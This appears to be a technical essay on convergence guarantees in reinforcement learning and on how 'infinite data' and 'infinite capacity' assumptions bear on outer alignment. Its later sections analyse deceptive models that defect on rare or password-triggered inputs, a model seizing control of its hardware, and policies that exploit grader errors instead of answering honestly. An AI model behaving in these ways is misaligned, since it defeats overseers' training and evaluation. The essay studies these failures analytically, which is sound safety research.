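The oldest theorems concern algorithms that learn how good each action is. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward, with discount factor γ, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q* value in each state.

Value iteration computes Q* when the environment's probabilities and rewards are already known. It starts from a table of guesses and replaces every entry by

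Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and a largest error of 10, 44 sweeps bring the error below 0.1. An entry that the algorithm never updates keeps its initial guess, and its error can spread to other entries.

Q-learning works without knowing the probabilities. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to s′, it moves one entry part of the way towards what the agent has just seen:

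Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the step sizes α shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem doesn't specify how the agent meets the last condition. In the maze with the coin and the chest, suppose that all entries start at 0, that the agent always picks the action with the highest value, and that its first attempt happens to end at the coin. Turning right at the first junction now has a positive value and turning left still has 0, so the agent takes the coin on every later attempt. Occasional random actions would fix this in a small maze. Turner's objection that real systems never try everything is aimed at the last condition. Some agents provably do try everything, but Q-learning alone doesn't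 guarantee that an agent will.

### What REINFORCE converges to

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, which runs the current policy and then makes the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes REINFORCE as the basis of PPO and GRPO, two algorithms that developers use to train language models.

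The easiest case to analyze is a bandit, a problem with one state in which every attempt consists of a single action. Each action a has a parameter θ(a), and the softmax makes its probability π(a) proportional to e^θ(a). If the agent picks a and receives reward R, REINFORCE with learning rate η makes these changes:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η(1 − π(a))R,

θ(b) ← θ(b) − ηπ(b)R for every other action b.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that this algorithm converges to the best action, with a shortfall in expected reward that shrinks like 1/t after t steps. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, proved convergence for any constant learning rate if no two actions have the same average reward. Robertson, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, removed that condition and extended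 the result to finite-horizon decision processes, where every attempt ends after a limited number of steps. They also proved that REINFORCE tries every action infinitely often without added exploration.

The factor 1 − π(a) explains why. As an action's probability approaches 1, picking that action changes the parameters less and less. Even if the agent picked the same action every time, the total probability of the other actions would fall no faster than 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent eventually picks a different action.

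In the bandit proofs every action has its own parameter, and the natural extension to many states gives every action its own parameter in every state. Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose the agent in the maze turns left with the same probability q at all three junctions, where q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and θ is the only parameter. With a learning rate of 1, an attempt that ends at the coin lowers θ by q, an attempt that ends in an empty corridor changes nothing, and an attempt that reaches the chest raises θ by 30(1 − q). As long as the agent finds only coins, q falls roughly like 1/t. The chance of three left turns, q³, then falls like 1/t³, so the sum of these chances over all attempts is finite. If q starts at 0.1, the sum is about 0.006, and the agent has a probability of about 99.4% of never reaching the chest, however long it trains.

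If each junction has its own parameters instead, those at the second and third junctions don't change until the agent finds the chest. The chance of finding it then falls only as 1/t, which is slow enough that the agent eventually finds it.

A language model can't have separate parameters for every state. Its state includes all the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calls it impractical to list every state and action, which is why practitioners use networks that generalize across them.

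### Two actions, two algorithms

The natural policy gradient is an alternative to REINFORCE that rescales each step to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In a bandit with known rewards, it adds ηr(a) to the parameter of each action. When learning from samples, if the agent picks action a and receives reward R, the update adds ηR/π(a) to that action's parameter only. Dividing by π(a) makes the estimate correct on average, because the agent picks a with probability π(a).

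Suppose that two actions always give rewards of 1 and 0.5, that the better one starts with a probability of 10%, and that the learning rate is 1. If the rewards are known, the natural policy gradient is faster, taking 5 steps to raise the better action's probability above 50%, compared with 14 for the exact version of REINFORCE.

With samples, it usually fails. Let p be the probability of the better action and o = p/(1 − p) its odds, which start at 1/9. Each time the agent picks the worse action, that action's parameter rises by 0.5/(1 − p). This is at least 0.5, so the odds of the better action shrink to at most e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of what they were. After t such picks in a row, they are at most e^(−t/2)/9. The agent picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + o), which is at least e^(−o). So the probability that it picks the worse action forever is at least

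exp(−(1/9)(1 + e^(−0.5) + e^(−1) + …)) = exp(−(1/9)/(1 − e^(−0.5))) ≈ 0.75.

Following the odds step by step gives 0.77. In about three runs out of four, then, the algorithm never once tries the better action.

Under REINFORCE, picking the worse action raises its parameter by 0.5p and lowers the other by 0.5p. The logarithm of the odds therefore falls by only p. For small p, this lowers p itself by about p², which means that 1/p grows by about 1. After t picks of the worse action, p is about 1/(10 + t). The probability that the better action is still untried after 1,000 steps is therefore about

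(9/10) × (10/11) × (11/12) × … × (1008/1009) = 9/1009 ≈ 0.009,

or about 1%. After a million steps it is about one in 100,000, and it tends to zero. When the agent does pick the better action for the first time, the odds of that action rise at least sixfold.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, proved that the natural policy gradient can get stuck in this way with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0. They simulated 100 runs at each of three learning rates, and 5% ended on the worse action at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any number of actions with positive rewards. The sampled natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling on each action, including the worst.

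To explain the difference, they ask how fast an algorithm would commit to an action if it sampled that action forever. If the probability of all the other actions falls faster than a power of 1/t greater than 1, there is a positive chance that the agent never tries them again. REINFORCE commits at the rate 1/t, right at the boundary, and the natural policy gradient commits exponentially fast. Mei and colleagues also prove a trade-off for algorithms that commit to some bad action as fast as to the best one and satisfy a mild further condition. Such an algorithm can't both reach the optimum with probability 1 and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. PPO and many other practical methods derive from the natural policy gradient, and the paper suggests that this is why their results vary so much with the random seed. (Running several copies and keeping the best is a provably good remedy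 in the bandit case.)

Subtracting the policy's current expected reward from the reward before each update can restore convergence. In the example, this baseline starts at 0.55, so picking the worse action now counts as −0.05, and the update makes that action slightly less likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient with this baseline, and with suitably controlled step sizes, reaches the global optimum with probability 1. For environments with many states, the paper assumes that attempts can begin in any state. Less noisy updates don't explain the benefit. In a bandit with three actions, Chung and colleagues found that the baseline with the least noise could lead to a suboptimal policy, while a noisier one led to the optimum with probability 1.

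So one standard reinforcement learning algorithm converges to the optimal policy while a closely related one does not, even in the same environment and with the same parameters. Anyone who relies on convergence in an argument has to specify the algorithm.

### How long convergence can take

In the maze with separate parameters at each junction, the agent is certain to find the chest eventually. Its chance starts at one in a thousand per attempt, but every coin makes it less likely to turn left at the first junction. With a learning rate of 1, the probability that it still hasn't found the chest after 10^60 attempts is about one half.

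Such delays can also occur without sampling. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies softmax policy gradient, the exact version of REINFORCE, on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Each action's parameter changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. That average starts at 0.149, so the best action's parameter initially rises at a rate of about 0.009 and the second-best action's at about 0.038. The policy moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. Expected reward rises throughout, and the reward curve would show a good start followed by a long plateau.

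With many states, such delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed environments in which softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall from the optimum down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter to the agent, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent. The theorem needs γ above 0.96, a large enough number of states and a small enough learning rate. Otherwise the conditions are favorable. The gradients are exact, attempts start in every state equally often, the initial policy picks all actions with equal probability, and no state has more than three actions.

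The construction is a chain of states in which learning the right action at one state depends on what the agent does at others. Li and colleagues show that the number of steps needed at each main state is at least roughly the number needed two places earlier, raised to the power of 1.5. If one state needed 1,000 steps, then, ignoring constants, the states two, four and six places later would need at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

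This is a worst case, and the paper doesn't claim that typical environments are like it. But it shows that a proof of convergence, even with exact gradients and a good starting point, implies nothing about what a training run of realistic length will reach.

The exact natural policy gradient avoids the problem. Li and colleagues cite a bound on the number of steps it needs to reach a shortfall of ε. The bound grows only like 1/((1 − γ)²ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for attempts of length H, with a shortfall that shrinks like H²/t, but leaves guarantees for sampled data to future work. Those guarantees matter because sampling made the natural policy gradient fail with two actions.

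### Local optima from limited features

Researchers can analyze a simpler case between a table and a neural network, in which each action has a few fixed features and the policy scores an action by a weighted sum of them before applying the softmax. With fewer weights than actions, the policy can't adjust each action's probability separately. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, cite a proof that such a policy class can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima.

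One of their examples shows how a single trap arises. Four actions give rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and each action has two features, which we can draw as an arrow on a map. The arrow points south for the action with reward 9, north for 8, west for 7 and east for 6. The policy's two weights also form an arrow, and when it is long, the policy nearly always picks the action whose arrow points the same way.

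Suppose the policy has settled on the action with reward 8, so its weights point north. To get a reward of 9, the weights must end up pointing south. If they turn through the west, the policy's reward drops to 7 on the way, and if they turn through the east, it drops to 6. Shrinking the weights to zero first doesn't help, because the policy then picks all four actions equally often and averages 7.5. Every route lowers the reward at first, so softmax policy gradient stays at 8 forever.

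If the actions with rewards 8 and 7 switch positions, the weights can move from the north, where the policy's reward is 7, through the west, where it is 8, to the south, where it is 9. Reward rises along the whole path, and softmax policy gradient reaches the optimum from any starting point. It is slow, though, and the paper's plots show 8.5 million steps of it, compared with 85 of the natural policy gradient. The exact natural policy gradient also avoids getting stuck at 8 in the original arrangement. In a third arrangement it does get stuck at 8, while softmax policy gradient reaches the optimum.

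Lin and colleagues show that such traps can remain even when the features are good enough to represent the rewards exactly. In their example, three actions have rewards of 12, 8 and 4, and a weighted sum of the features gives exactly these numbers. Yet from some starting points, softmax policy gradient fails to reach the best action whatever the learning rate. It can also succeed with features that represent the rewards badly. It helps if some weighted sum of the features ranks the actions in the right order and the features also meet a further condition on how they relate to one another.

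Neural networks learn their own features, so none of these examples transfers to them directly. Mei and Osband give a mild reason for optimism. They designed a modified gradient that escapes bad actions quickly when every action has its own parameters, but they found a counterexample where it gets stuck when states share parameters. On a task using images of handwritten digits, a network with shared parameters still recovered from bad starting points faster with their method than with the ordinary gradient. However, one experiment with a small network doesn't replace the missing theorem.

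### Language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with an advantage over an agent in a maze, because its earlier training has already made many good responses fairly likely. Huang and colleagues ask whether this is enough for fast convergence. They treat a whole response as one action and construct a problem with one prompt, to which the initial model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Twenty samples would therefore include an optimal response with a probability of at least 97%. Yet even with exact gradients, REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the highest reward.

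Early in training, the policy shifts towards responses that are better than average but not optimal. Expected reward rises while the probability of the optimal responses falls almost to zero, and the gradient that would raise that probability again shrinks with it. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but the penalty has to be weak if the policy is to improve much, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the probability has fallen. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly replacing the initial model in the penalty with the latest policy solves the problem. In the same example, the number of steps then grows only about as fast as 1/ε³. Their full guarantee covers policies and rewards that are linear in the same fixed features.

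Gradients can also vanish when the model's responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward. The exact gradient is the average of (R − J) · ∇log π, where R is the reward, J is the expected reward, and ∇log π is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is about 0.01. It is just as small if the model fails once in 10,000 attempts, so a small gradient doesn't distinguish a hopeless policy from a nearly perfect one. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin et al., 2023) makes this point about language models.

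Sampling makes the problem worse. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight responses contains no solution about 99% of the time. All eight then score the same, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the scores, which enlarges small differences but doesn't help when all the scores are equal.

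The freedom to use any learning rate doesn't seem to carry over to language models either. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) analyzes training with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. It derives a threshold for the learning rate, below which training converges and above which performance collapses. The threshold depends on response length and the current success rate, so a fixed learning rate that works early in training can be too large later. The success rate can then level off below 100%, however long training continues.

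A convergence theorem also has to cover the update the algorithm actually makes. The gradient of the discounted objective weights the decision at time t by γ^t, but many policy gradient implementations drop this weight while still discounting the rewards that come after the decision. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update direction is not the gradient of any function.

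Two decisions are enough to see why. Suppose an agent goes on to a second stage with probability p, and there earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Each probability depends on its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ₁)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ₂)). The usual update moves the parameters on average in the direction

g₁ = γp(1 − p)q and g₂ = pq(1 − q).

If this update were the gradient of some function, the rate at which g₁ changes with θ₂ would equal the rate at which g₂ changes with θ₁. The first rate is γp(1 − p)q(1 − q) and the second is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), so they differ unless γ = 1. In this example the update still improves both decisions. Nota and Thomas constructed an example in which the update converges to the worst possible policy, measured by either discounted or undiscounted reward.

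Reinforcement learning for language models usually doesn't discount rewards, so γ = 1 and the discrepancy disappears. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves convergence results for this setting. Its result for the natural policy gradient requires the starting policy to give every action a positive probability, as a softmax does. It also requires the distribution of starting states to include every state, a condition that training on a finite collection of prompts doesn't satisfy.

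## Unlimited data and the distribution it comes from

A finite collection of prompts leaves out most of the states a language model could start from, and sampling from the same collection forever wouldn't add any. As the number of examples D goes to infinity, a policy's average reward approaches

J_P(π) = Σ P(x) · r(π, x),

where the sum runs over situations x, P(x) is the probability of situation x, and r(π, x) is the reward that policy π can expect in it. If P(x) = 0, the situation drops out of the sum, and the policy can do anything there at no cost. "Infinite data" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies P.

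People who use the phrase may mean any of three distributions. P may be the training distribution, whatever it contains. It may have full coverage, so that every situation and action that matters has a nonzero chance of appearing. Or it may include deployment, the situations the system meets once people are using it. In the video game with the coin, infinitely many levels from the training distribution would still all have the coin at the right-hand end. With full coverage, some levels would have the coin elsewhere. Data that include deployment would contain the coin positions the agent later meets, which may not be all the possible ones.

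### Hubinger's definition of outer alignment

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a definition to separate faults in a training objective from faults in what a model learns from it. He called an objective "outer aligned" if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal its behaviour reveals would not lead to actions we would judge to be bad. Rewarding a model for making as many paperclips as possible is not outer aligned, because more data would not make that a good goal.

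After a reader asked which distribution the infinite data came from, Hubinger clarified in a footnote that the model must have optimal loss on all the data points it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, it must follow the optimal policy for the decision process it actually experiences. Hubinger confirmed in the comments that this includes deployment.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system only encounters a finite number of data points, so a model could meet the condition by memorizing the answers. Ngo assumed that Hubinger meant all the data points the system *could* encounter. Hubinger rejected this stronger condition because it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, which makes it harder to define. He required only that the model give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives.

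Another commenter thought this didn't answer Ngo, which seems right. The definition covers all optimal models, and a lookup table with the right answers is one of them. If a lookup table isn't intent aligned, then no objective is outer aligned. Hubinger's condition does guarantee good answers for the whole life of the system, provided the loss measures the right thing. But two models can agree on every input they ever receive and differ on inputs they never receive. What a model is trying to do depends partly on those other inputs, which the condition doesn't cover.

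The condition also makes a learner's starting assumptions irrelevant. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a later post, uses the condition to defend objectives that reward accurate prediction. Different universal priors (very general starting assumptions for a Bayesian predictor) lead to different predictions, so perfect reasoning from one of them doesn't guarantee optimal predictions. If "optimal" means optimal loss on every data point, a predictor that goes wrong because of its prior is not optimal, and its failure doesn't count against the objective.

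### When the mix of training and deployment matters

John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, argued that including deployment data still leaves the distribution unspecified. The training distribution could supply 25% of the data or 98%, and the optimal policy could differ between the two. The share from deployment could also shrink toward zero as the data grow. For example, if √D of the D examples come from deployment, their number grows without bound, but the optimal policy in the limit is the one that does best on the training distribution.

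Hubinger replied that this is a problem only for reinforcement learning, where one can specify the decision process that the model will face. In supervised learning, he argued, perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, however rare. Wentworth answered that this holds only if identical inputs always have the same label. A medical scan, for instance, doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the patient has cancer, so in an infinite dataset the same image would appear with both labels.

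Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training hospitals and 30% in the hospitals that later use the system, and that the image is equally common in both. If 98% of the data come from the training hospitals, 59.4% of the patients with this image have cancer, and the best yes-or-no answer is "yes". If 25% of the data come from the training hospitals, 37.5% have cancer, and the best answer is "no". Wentworth added that the same problem arises when the learner treats different images alike.

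Hubinger accepted that the definition excludes such cases by assumption, because he meant it to set generalization aside. Wentworth wanted a definition that separates errors of generalization from other errors, and thought Hubinger's definition works only where errors of generalization never occur.

The disagreement depends on whether one policy can be optimal in every situation, not so much on whether the learning is supervised or reinforcement learning. If one policy can, J_P is highest only when the policy is optimal wherever P(x) is above zero, and the proportions make no difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds in reinforcement learning for agents that can observe which level of a game they are in. Such an agent's shortfall on a mix of levels is the average of its shortfalls on the separate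 levels, and the best policy brings all of them to zero. If the agent can't tell two levels apart and they call for different actions, some shortfall is unavoidable, and the best way to distribute it depends on the mix. The two mazes with the chest in different places were an example of this.

### Whether deception can survive infinite data

Hubinger concluded from the definition that infinite data would rule out deception, because a deceptive model must defect on at least one input. A deceptive model is much like a schemer, and it defects when it stops behaving well and acts on its own goal. Hubinger's conclusion applies only to the limit and doesn't address how likely training is to produce such a model.

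The claim is false if the infinite data comes only from the training distribution, because a model that defects only on inputs with probability zero in training has exactly the same loss as one that never defects. Wentworth pointed out that a model may also defect on inputs that are rare in training but common in deployment, and still score well in training.

If the data include deployment, and the model has optimal loss on every input it receives, then it never defects in a way that raises its loss. But this follows directly from the assumption, and it implies nothing about a model whose training ended before deployment began. It also doesn't rule out a deceptive model that would defect on seeing a password nobody ever types, because that model still has optimal loss on every input it receives.

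The claim excludes deceptive models, and not just deceptive acts, only if training covers every input that could occur, the loss is higher for every defection than for good behaviour, and the model is exactly optimal. Approximate optimality isn't enough. If a model defects on inputs with a total probability of one in a billion, and each defection adds one point of loss, its average loss is only a billionth of a point above the minimum.

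One commenter described a gap that remains even under these assumptions. A model is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, but it is also a program running on a physical computer. On some input, the program might exploit a flaw in the computer and take control of it while the function's formal output is still correct. A loss that depends only on outputs would then be optimal on every data point. Hubinger replied that we can define the output to include such effects. That saves the claim, but the loss must then cover everything the computation does to the world, whereas an ordinary training loss covers only the text or moves that the model produces.

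### A grader that is almost never wrong

Developers can't easily build a loss that catches every defection, because graders make mistakes. Suppose a system answers one question per episode, and a grader gives a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 otherwise. In a fraction ε of episodes, the answer key is wrong, so the grader rejects the true answer and accepts a particular false one. The system can tell from the question which episodes these are.

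An honest policy always gives the true answer and earns 1 − ε per episode on average. A grader-matching policy gives whatever answer the grader will accept and earns 1, so it is optimal for any ε above zero. This holds only if the system can predict the grader's errors. If the grader reversed its verdicts at random, no policy could exploit the mistakes, and honesty would be optimal as long as ε was below one half.

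With finite data, the system may never meet an error. The chance that D episodes include at least one is

1 − (1 − ε)^D ≈ 1 − e^(−εD).

For ε = 10^(−5) and 10,000 episodes, the chance of meeting at least one error is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of training runs, the honest policy and the grader-matching policy would earn the same reward in every episode. The chance of meeting an error reaches 50% at about 69,000 episodes and 95% at about 300,000. So even if an argument correctly identifies the optimal policy under infinite data, most runs of realistic length may not reward that policy more than the honest one.

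If ε = 0, both policies earn 1 in every episode, so more data can't separate them, and the outcome depends on how training selects among equally good policies. At every positive ε, only the grader-matching policy is optimal of the two, so treating a nearly perfect grader as perfect changes the conclusion. The outcome also depends on how fast the error rate falls relative to how fast the data grow. If developers make the grader ten times more reliable whenever they collect ten times more data, εD stays at 0.1, and the chance of meeting an error stays at about 9.5% even as the data grow without bound and the error rate falls to zero.

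Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. An honest system here is one that reports what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. In their example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers who see only the same measurements ask it whether the sun was shining. An honest system gives its own best guess, while a system that simulates the evaluation gives the answer the developers would judge to be true. The theorem leaves open how often such training would succeed, and it doesn't cover strategies that examine the system's internal workings.

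### Which added data remove the failure

The coin game, CoinRun, resembles the grader with ε = 0, because seeking the coin and running to the right earn the same reward in training. It is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

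An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so the success rate alone can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. These levels don't have to look like the test levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to get coins anywhere. This helped because the coin was no longer always at the end of the level. More variation was needed in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues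 placed the goal at random within a region around one corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common such levels have to be. In one of their games, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a small maze, usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese. They varied the share of levels with randomly placed cheese from one in 100,000 to one in ten, trained for 200 million steps, and tested the mouse on levels of that kind. With ordinary training, the mouse favored the corner unless the share was about 10%. In a second maze, where a dish usually marked the position of the cheese, about 1% was enough.

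Their settings imply about 1.6 million training levels per run. At a share of 1%, the mouse in the first maze had therefore trained on roughly 16,000 levels with randomly placed cheese and still hadn't reliably learned to seek it. Coverage held, and an exactly optimal policy would have gone to the cheese, but training didn't find that policy. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose the total reward per level is at most 1 and training finds only a policy within 0.01 of the optimum. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most 1% of levels, a policy that always heads for the corner can be within that margin, so training isn't guaranteed to rule it out.

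More training on the same mix helped only a little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the maze with the dish to 1,500 million steps. At a share of 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, the extra steps brought diminishing returns.

Changing the mix of levels during training worked better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that replay the levels where the agent's regret is highest, meaning its reward falls furthest short of the best achievable. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods make such levels more common. In the first maze, all the methods worked with a 1% share of these levels. The strongest method, which could change levels slightly and used the exact best achievable reward, worked at every nonzero share tested. At a share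 of zero, even this method worked only if its changes could include moving the cheese.

These methods approximate an objective called minimax expected regret, which measures each policy's expected regret on the mix of levels where it is highest. This answers Wentworth's objection differently from Hubinger, because nobody has to choose the proportions of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, when the agent can observe the level, a policy within some margin of the best on this objective is within the same margin of optimal on every distribution over the levels. But the set of levels must include the situations that matter, and the reward must be correct in all of them. With the faulty grader, an honest policy has a regret of 1 in exactly the episodes where the answer key is wrong. A method that prioritizes high-regret episodes would replay them and train the system to match the grader.

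Behavior that training leaves open needn't be random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using every pair from a set of 24 (276 pairs). The training objective didn't constrain these choices, but in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than color, and a preference learned in the first stage could persist after training on a different goal.

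### Training on past deployment

Developers can't train on all of deployment in advance, but they can keep updating a model on recent tasks. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models for which this doesn't work. They first trained a small model to imitate two characters, each about half the time. One answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. Reinforcement learning on A alone selected the character that refuses B, so the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

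In another version, the labels were years. The model imitated three characters, which answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025 improved accuracy for that year, and further training on 2026 did the same for 2026. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout because the researchers had built in the failure by having all three characters refuse those questions. The experiment shows that regular updates can keep fixing the last failure without preventing the next one, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen in a model not designed to fail.

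## Unlimited model capacity and the order of limits

A network can't learn a policy that no setting of its parameters can express, even with endless data. Unlimited capacity removes this obstacle, but training may still miss the best policy, and there may be several best policies. In the video game with the coin, a network with more parameters can still express both "seek the coin" and "run to the right", as well as additional policies that act the same on the training levels but differently elsewhere.

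### A lookup table and a general procedure

Suppose a system faces S equally likely situations, each with one right action. A lookup table with C entries, one per situation, gives the right action in a fraction min(C/S, 1) of situations and fails in the rest. A compact general procedure, whose size doesn't depend on S, is right in 95% of situations.

If C goes to infinity while S stays fixed, the table eventually covers everything and beats the general procedure. If S goes to infinity while C stays fixed, the table covers a vanishing share and loses. In symbols, where the inner limit comes first,

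lim_(S→∞) lim_(C→∞) min(C/S, 1) = 1, but lim_(C→∞) lim_(S→∞) min(C/S, 1) = 0.

If C and S grow together, the table wins only when C/S is above 0.95, so it can lose even as its size grows without bound. For example, if C = S^0.9, a table for ten billion situations has a billion entries and is right only 10% of the time.

Training also has to fill the entries. If it draws D situations at random, the expected share of the S situations that it meets at least once is

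1 − (1 − 1/S)^D ≈ 1 − e^(−D/S).

So a table with room for every situation reaches 95% only once D is about 3S, for example three million draws for a million situations. If C and S go to infinity while D stays fixed, the table loses again.

The table resembles a system with many narrow habits, and the general procedure resembles one with a single general aim. Someone who expects a huge network to learn a separate habit for every situation is letting C go to infinity first, while someone who expects varied training environments to force a single aim on the system, such as seeking reward wherever it appears, is letting S go to infinity first. Each may be right about their own limit. For a real system, we would need to know the ratio of C to S, which is hard to estimate because situations are not equally likely and there is no agreed way to count them. For example, two prompts that differ by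 one word might count as one situation or two.

A policy can also combine a general procedure with a table of exceptions. It is then right in a fraction min(0.95 + C/S, 1) of situations, so it needs table entries for only 5% of situations to be perfect. It beats the pure table whenever C is smaller than S. Limited capacity therefore makes a general procedure valuable without ruling out narrow habits alongside it. Once C reaches S, the pure table is perfect too and both policies get the same reward, though weight decay may still favor one of them, as in the grokking experiments. The comparison also doesn't show whether the general procedure aims at the task or at reward.

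### Language models with fixed data and unlimited computation

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied what happens to language models when data are fixed and computation is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on held-out text. Their standard recipe repeats the text and enlarges the network, with a customary weight decay of 0.1. Even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, making the network about ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so the best size under this recipe is finite.

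They then tuned weight decay as well, which raised it to 3.2 for the two largest models. The loss now fell steadily with size and fitted the formula

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The formula puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model at about 3.47, already close to the limit.

Another way to add capacity is to use an ensemble, which averages the raw scores of K networks. Kim and colleagues trained the members separately, with different starting parameters and data orders. As K grew, the gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

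| Recipe, on the same 200 million tokens | What goes to infinity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, tuned | nothing | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay | parameters | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300M-parameter models, settings best for one model | members | 3.34 |
| Ensemble of 300M-parameter models, settings best for an endless ensemble | members | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | members and parameters | 3.17 |

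The two results for 300M-parameter ensembles differ because the best settings for a single network are not the best for an ensemble. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay makes a single network worse but improves an ensemble with unlimited members. The result therefore depends on whether the developer chooses the settings before or after taking the limit.

All the losses in the table except 3.75 are extrapolations. The formula for single networks has three constants fitted to only four model sizes. Its estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds, but this reflects the noise between runs, not whether the curve has the right shape. The 3.17 is even less certain because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other fitted curves. The ranking has some direct support, since the measured loss of the ensemble of three was below 3.43.

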